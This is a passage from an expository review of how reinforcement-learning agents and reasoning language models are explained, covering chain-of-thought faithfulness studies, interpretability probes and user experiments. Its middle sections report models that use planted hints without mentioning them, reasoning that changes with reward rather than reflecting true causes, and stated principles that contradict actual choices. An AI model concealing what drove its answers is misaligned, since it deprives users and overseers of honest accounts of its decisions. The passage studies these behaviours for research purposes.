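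Images are a more serious obstacle. A tree that tested individual pixels would be useless to a reader, so these methods usually start from a list of objects and their positions. VIPER's Atari Pong tree used seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent methods rely on another neural network to find the objects in the image. Users cannot read this network either, but they can compare its output with the screen and see when it detects a ball that isn't there. If an object is missing because nobody thought to include it, the tree cannot take it into account, and users may not notice.

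A list of objects can also be too long. None of the policies that Kohler and colleagues extracted could solve Seaquest, a submarine game they described with 180 numbers per state. Across their tasks, the number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how readable a good policy could be. A hospital agent could read patient records instead of images, but if it used 180 measurements per patient, developers might have just as much trouble finding a short policy that worked.

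## Whether agents that write out their reasoning are still black boxes

Many policy-based agents are now language models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning. Before such a model answers or acts, it writes a passage of reasoning, which researchers call its **chain of thought**. If a doctor asked it to choose between two painkillers, it might write that drug A works faster but could harm this patient's weak kidneys, and then recommend drug B.

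The passage gives an expected consequence, why it matters and an alternative, as premise 1 requires. Premises 3 and 4 do not rule it out, because they are about numbers and parameters, not text. If such text reliably gave the agent's reasons, a user could read it to inspect a decision.

### How training shapes the text

A language model writes one **token** at a time, each a word or part of a word. *LambdaPO* (2026) describes the model as a policy. The state is the question plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the network gives a probability for every possible token. A 1,000-token response is therefore 1,000 actions. Some tokens make up the reasoning and others the answer, or a command such as clicking a button, but the network produces them all in the same way.

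In a common version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 20 kg, at 15 mg per kilogram. Four attempts might go like this:

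| Attempt | Written reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies 15 by 20 | 300 mg | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Adds 15 and 20, then gives 300 as a usual dose | 300 mg | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Multiplies 15 by 20 but drops a zero | 30 mg | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Divides 20 by 15 | 1.3 mg | 0 | −1 |

As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. The policy-gradient update therefore encourages the pointless addition in attempt 2 as strongly as the multiplication in attempt 1, and discourages the correct method in attempt 3 along with the slip. Over many questions, training should favor sound reasoning because it leads to correct answers more often. But a lucky attempt can have a large effect. If it is the only correct attempt in eight, every token in it gets an advantage of 2.65. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing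 from the question.

The written reasoning is therefore part of the behaviour that the reward shapes. The model is rewarded for text that leads to correct answers, whether or not that text describes how the network reached them. A model that reached the answer before writing anything and then wrote out a tidy calculation would get the same reward as one that needed the calculation.

This reward does not make the text readable either. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers then trained its successor, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking and encouraged it to keep to one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that encouraging the model to keep to one language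 reduced its performance. Users find R1's reasoning easier to follow because the developers trained the model to write clearly, so the clarity is not evidence that the reasoning is accurate.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

Written reasoning is **faithful** to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that this process is hard to interpret directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour. For example, they plant a hint in a question and check whether the model uses it without mentioning it.

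*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends a test of this kind that Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. Chen's team added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it.

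Chen and colleagues also tested models that reinforcement learning rewarded for using hints. The models used the hints more, but mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. We would expect this from the GRPO calculation, because the models earned a reward for using a hint but none for mentioning it.

Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Models switched this way 10,276 times when given written hints. A Claude model then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. As a second check, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed the remaining cases to three other language models, which decided by majority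 vote.

| What the hint claimed | Mentioned, by Claude's judgement | Mentioned, by the second check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
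| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgement, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended little on model size. These rates are much higher than those Anthropic found, but they do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different criteria for what counts as a mention.

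The professor hint shows how much those criteria matter. A model could mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently. Its reasoning would conceal why the answer changed but could still pass a search for the word "professor". A rate of 97.3% may therefore mean only that the models nearly always mentioned the professor.

A user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning.

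These tests measure how often models fail to mention one known influence, chosen because it is easy to plant. In ordinary use, nobody knows which influence to look for. The results may not carry over to newer models either. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

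There is a good argument that the written reasoning must sometimes be faithful. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper. The written steps are then part of the calculation, so a reader can follow at least some of what produced the answer.

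Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, provide some evidence on this, although they set out to answer a different question. They gave five models 100 problems that required calculating a medical value from a patient's notes. Each model answered with its reasoning left blank, with its own reasoning, and with reasoning that another model had written. Before passing the reasoning on, the researchers used a further model to remove any statement of the answer. Two of the models scored as follows:

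| Reasoning supplied | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% |
| Its own | 24% | 43% |
| The other model's | 44% | 26% |

GPT-OSS-20B did about as well without any reasoning as with its own, so it does not seem to have needed the written reasoning for these problems. But its score fell to 26% when it was given the weaker model's reasoning. A model can therefore follow reasoning it is given even when it could answer without it. Averaged over all five models, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy only from 29% to 32%. Much harder problems would better test the argument from long division.

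Even when a model needs to write something, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. Pal and colleagues cite research in which models learned to use meaningless filler tokens for their calculations, and other work in which models reasoned successfully with invalid intermediate steps. Young describes a more direct test by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. A user therefore cannot assume that a model that relied on its text for one task did so for another.

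Pal and colleagues mainly tested whether reasoning from one model leads other models to the same answer. On the medical problems, shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning more convincing to other models without making their answers more accurate. The researchers trained a small DeepSeek model with GRPO and gave its reasoning to the five other models. Agreement among them rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a small Llama model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

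One way to check an explanation is to show it to a second model. If the second model reaches the same conclusion, the explanation is clear enough to follow, but it may still be wrong or differ from the process that led the first model to its answer.

### What explanations add to a prediction

A doctor could test a model's explanation by changing the case. If the model's explanation for rejecting drug A is the patient's kidneys, it should be more likely to recommend drug A for a similar patient with healthy kidneys. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted that model's answer to a similar question with one or two details changed, once without seeing the explanation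 and once after seeing it.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, the gain would be 30%, because their accuracy would have risen by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. The result was similar when the predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. This is evidence that the text is informative about the model, because the predictors already had the model's original answer and still did better with the text.

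Most of the gain, however, did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In the other four families of models, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Most of the gain thus came from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. Mayne and colleagues take the small advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

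Some explanations made predictions worse. For about 6% to 15% of questions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

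At least for some older language models, reasoning written before an answer was no more useful for predicting the model's behavior than a justification written afterwards. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two, using explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Step-by-step reasoning improved a weaker model's predictions by 30.2 percentage points on average, and later justifications improved them by 31.5. For a stronger model, the improvements were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

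The text therefore makes a language model less of a black box than the heating table, because it contains claims that a user can test, unlike a Q-value. But the text is more reliable on average than in any single case, and the user has to decide whether to believe one particular explanation. The user can test it by asking the model about changed cases, which is easy with a yes-or-no question but much harder once an agent has acted on a live website.

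### Explaining a web agent's mistakes from its network

If the written reasoning is unreliable, developers can look inside the network for the cause of a failure. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* describes an attempt to do this with a language model of about 7 billion parameters that operated live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of available actions and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it made up an action that was not on the list. On a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, when it could have clicked "Shop".

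The researchers trained a linear probe, the kind of weighted sum that recovered plans from the Sokoban agent, to detect these mistakes from the network's activations. Given one step with an invented action and one with a valid action, the probe correctly distinguished them about 80% of the time, before the agent had written any tokens. So the tendency to make the mistake was often present before the agent wrote any reasons for it.

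Changing the activations along the direction a later probe had found corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into mistakes. This would be useful to developers, but it came with little explanation. The correction was much less effective when the same list of actions was presented in a different format, so the probe had apparently learned something about the format as well as the mistake.

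The researchers had no more success finding the parts of the network responsible for the mistakes. Adjusting selected groups of components corrected at most 8.9% of them. The list of actions clearly influenced the agent, but the researchers could not identify which feature of the list caused the mistakes. The information the agent relied on also varied between steps. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history, even when the researchers scrambled the list.

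In the maze and in Sokoban, researchers could change one thing and compare the two runs, but they could not do this as cleanly on a website. When they removed the valid action the agent had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. The developers of such an agent could warn a user that its next click was likely to fail, but could not yet explain what on the page had caused the mistake.

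## How well people understand agents when shown explanations

Reward bars, saliency maps and summaries give users some of the information that a Q-value or an action probability leaves out. Only experiments with people can show whether users can use that information. Researchers ask participants to describe how an agent works, predict its next action, name its priorities or rate their own understanding. In studies with doctors, they record whether an explanation changes a prescription. These measures often give conflicting results, even within one experiment.

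### Describing an agent that plays a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well people understood the agent whose values showed "paranoia" about damage to its allies. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Ninety-seven of them had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Everyone watched the agent make the same 14 decisions about which of four areas of the map to attack.

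At each decision, participants saw the map and predicted the agent's choice. They then saw what the agent did, with a display that depended on their group:

| Group | What participants saw after each prediction |
|---|---|
| Control | The agent's action and the score |
| Saliency | The same, plus maps of what affected the agent's values |
| Rewards | The same as control, plus bars for six types of reward |
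| Everything | The action, score, maps and bars |

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers awarded up to 25% for each of four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, and adjusted the total slightly for finer points and mistakes. The group that saw everything scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). If the displays had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 experiments.

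The researchers also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and found that the bars helped (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086). The two displays drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the maps.

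Only eight participants mentioned the paranoia, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of the participants saw the bars, so roughly seven in eight of those who did looked at the distorted values throughout the session without mentioning them. Some may have noticed and not written it down, but a user who relied on the bars to find this fault would probably have missed it.

### Predicting what the agent will do

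The results were less encouraging when the same participants predicted the agent's choices. No group got better with practice, although everyone saw the correct answer after each prediction. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. But when the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than random guessing among the four areas.

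In one of these cases, an enemy tank was threatening an ally, but the agent attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Most people expected it to attack the tank, and 77% got the decision wrong. In another, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and nobody in the Rewards group predicted it. People can already predict an agent that does what they would do, so they need explanations most when it does something else, and in these cases the explanations did not help enough.

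More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the group that saw everything had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. At one of these decisions, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant who had seen both displays tried to consider the agent's health, which objects were enemies and how much health they had, and chose the wrong area.

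The group that saw everything also took more extra time at every decision than the sum of the extra time for the maps and the extra time for the bars. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

Explanations in words have done better at helping people predict what an agent will do. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They drew a graph of how quantities in the game affect one another, then used the agent's experience to estimate the strength of each link. A program answers questions by following the links from an action to the reward. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, it answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

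They recruited 120 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them into four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it had taken one action or not taken another. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips:

| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Which quantity the action was likely to increase | 56% |
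| Causal, in detail | 63% |
| Causal, shortened | 68% |

The shortened causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation and the simpler explanations that named one quantity. The detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either of those, which fits the finding that more information can hinder understanding.

These explanations include an expected consequence and its purpose, both of which premise 1 requires. But people drew the graph, so it reflects their understanding of the game and not necessarily what the agent learned. One check is to have a program predict the agent's actions from the same equations. The predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time for the StarCraft agent but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. An explanation of the robot in this form might sound just as sensible but be much less reliable.

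When people explain an agent in their own words, they tend to look further ahead. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed 240 explanations from 30 people and found that most referred to a later action that the current one made possible. The researchers therefore added this later action to the causal explanations. For example, the agent is training marines so that it can attack. They then tested 90 people in three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each:

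| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal, with the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle against an enemy base | 38% correct | About 50% | 60% |
| Rescue of a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building task shared with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations that included the later action worked better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios. Causal explanations without the later action worked significantly better than giving no explanation only in the battle scenario, and a second statistical test did not confirm that difference. These results only partly support the earlier finding about causal explanations.

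The biggest gain came in the shared task, where participants chose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting the agent's. Choosing well required knowing what the agent was preparing to do. An explanation of only the current action prepared people to cooperate only slightly better than no explanation did, which supports premise 5.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) developed a method that builds the graph automatically. It estimates from recorded games how the number of one type of unit affects the number of another, though people still choose which quantities to include. Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen over the next few steps of a game. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight with a chart of feature importance and access to earlier moves. The result is only suggestive because there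 were so few answers, and Zhang and colleagues present it that way. They also describe the graph as a surrogate for the policy's behaviour, not an account of the network's calculations.

### Naming an agent's priorities

A user may be more interested in what an agent values than in what it will do next. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing what an agent values. One was reward decomposition, shown as bars beside still images, and the other was video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the program that looks for situations where the choice of action matters most. Some participants instead saw clips or images from randomly chosen moments, which made four conditions.

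The researchers trained four agents to drive on a motorway and three to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with different priorities. For each pair of goals, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, online participants said which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent. There were 127 participants for driving and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

Reward bars improved the answers in both games. The HIGHLIGHTS clips did better than random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man, and combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars gave no significant overall advantage over the bars alone. The combination may help when two priorities are close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants identified the more important of the two at these rates:

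| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% |
| Random images with reward bars | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS images with reward bars | 55% |

People who only watched the car did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time because there were three possible answers. Even with the most helpful display, almost half of people were wrong about a preference of 8 to 5.

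Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the bars. Participants had to say which type of reward mattered most to the agent, and the bars show the agent's value for each type. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, the source of the bars. A participant could therefore do well by choosing the tallest bar. This rule would fail in house 2, where the largest component had no effect on the heating agent's choice.

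### What people say they understand

Asking people whether an explanation helped is easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In the first StarCraft experiment, participants given shortened causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those given none. They rated their understanding 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Their trust in the agent was not significantly higher either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

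In the study of agents' priorities, too, people were not more satisfied with the explanations that helped them more. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who saw reward bars named the agents' priorities much more accurately than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, yet average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in all of these groups. In the driving study, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the conditions. These ratings would not have helped someone choose the more effective display.

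People can even prefer displays that might make them perform worse. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) showed 82 people pairs of explanations for an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that best helped them understand the agent, then said what had influenced their choices. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy over those of one action, and explanations with plenty of information over brief ones.

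The preference for whole strategies fits the evidence that single choices are not enough, but the pilot study didn't test whether the preferred explanations improved understanding. Van der Waa and colleagues also note that the best single move on the grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The preference for more information is a less reliable guide to design, because in the 14-decision experiment the people with the most information sometimes made the worst predictions.

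People can also misunderstand explanations that get high ratings. The eight players who tried CausalXRL rated most aspects of its explanations above 4 out of 5 on average. But one of them saw that two types of unit each had a negative effect on the other and found this hard to understand. He recognised the loop as a trade-off in what the agent could build after a researcher explained it, but most users of a finished product would not have that help.

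People who rate their own understanding of an agent usually have nothing to check it against. Septon and colleagues ask how to give users feedback on that understanding. Showing them the right answers may not be enough, since participants in the 14-decision experiment made a prediction, saw what the agent actually did each time, and still did not improve.

### Doctors who receive treatment advice

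Two studies tested intensive-care staff with advice from the AI Clinician, a real reinforcement learning system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements. It then recommends whichever of up to 25 dose combinations has the highest Q-value for that group.

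When it makes a decision, the AI Clinician therefore works like a much larger version of the heating table, with no neural network. Its values range from −100 to 100 and depend only on survival, so they are clearer than the heating agent's points. But the system learned from hospital records, and nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients under different treatment.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for a series of patients on a screen. Depending on the case, a doctor saw only the patient's data, or also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation. The researchers measured how far the average prescription moved from what doctors chose with the data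 alone:

| Extra information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The advice changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. Doctors spent 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 without it, and time did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. They rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings may be a poor way to evaluate explanations.

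In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on more recent records and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians. They chose four cases in which its advice differed from what clinicians had usually done for similar patients. Each clinician treated one patient without advice, one with the recommendation alone, one with a chart of important measurements, and one with a chart of five treatments ranked by their values, which also showed how often clinicians had chosen each treatment.

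Clinicians said the explanations increased their confidence, and they rated the advice significantly more useful with the chart of measurements than without it. But neither chart appeared to change how often they agreed with the recommendation. They always saw the displays in the same order, so their ratings may have improved partly because they were getting used to the system.

The clinicians' comments as they worked show why simply counting agreements is too crude. Some clinicians ignored the advice in every decision, some relied on part of it every time, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Many did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, which means following one part of a recommendation, such as the advice on fluids, and rejecting or delaying another.

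The explanations in both studies were feature lists, which showed the measurements that led the system to put a patient in a particular group, such as low blood pressure. They didn't answer a doctor's questions about treatment, such as what extra fluid was likely to do for that patient or why a vasopressor would be worse. Sivaraman and colleagues chose this kind of explanation because methods designed for reinforcement learning generally needed a differently trained agent or an accurate model of how patients respond. The weak results are therefore evidence against feature lists, but we can't conclude much from them about explanations that contain the reasons in premise 1.

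The ranked treatments came closer because clinicians could compare alternatives. But the rankings still showed only each treatment's total value, and the AI Clinician often gave several treatments similar totals.

Agreement is also a doubtful measure of understanding. A doctor who understands a bad recommendation should reject it, so a good explanation should increase agreement with good recommendations and reduce agreement with bad ones. Neither study could check this because nobody knew the best treatment for each patient. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians were given deliberately poor advice about antidepressants, and explanations did not protect them from following it.

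*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar approach for sepsis. Its researchers wrote the dosing advice themselves and defined some extreme doses as unsafe. One of their four types of explanation described in words the difference in Q-value between the recommended treatment and the alternatives, to indicate whether the recommendation was much better or only slightly better. Made-up advice can show how doctors react to such an explanation, but not whether the explanation would be true of a trained agent, whose Q-values may be badly wrong, as the traffic-light agent's were.

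### Do results from small games apply to professionals?

Most of the people who improved in these experiments were students or paid online workers, and they watched an agent play a game for two hours at most. A professional knows the field, is responsible for the outcome and may use the same agent for years. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* warns that its results might not hold for more complex games, and that 14 decisions may be too few for people to form a good understanding of an agent.

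This objection applies most strongly to the successful explanations. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man divide naturally into pills, ghosts and dying, so a bar for each type is informative. The AI Clinician's reward concerns only survival, so its chart would have a single bar. The StarCraft explanations used a graph of nine quantities whose connections the researchers could draw by hand. Drawing such a graph for the AI Clinician would be harder, because it uses more than 40 measurements and experts disagree about how treatment affects an individual patient with sepsis.

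The failures are more likely to carry over. Participants in the strategy game had only four options and at least eight minutes for each decision, while the doctors took less than a minute and a half per case, so a busy professional would probably find it no easier to combine several displays. People also mispredicted the agent when its choice went against their own idea of a sensible move. Professionals hold such ideas more firmly, and an agent that disagrees with standard practice will often go against them.

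In the one experiment to test whether familiarity with the subject helps, Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between people's experience of StarCraft and how well they predicted what the agent would do, although the experiment used a simplified game that differed from the one they knew.

Expertise does help professionals notice when an explanation makes no sense. Several doctors in the prescribing study commented that the measurements in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible, an objection a student could not have raised. But the doctors could not tell from the list of measurements whether the system had made a mistake or had found a real pattern that doctors had not noticed.
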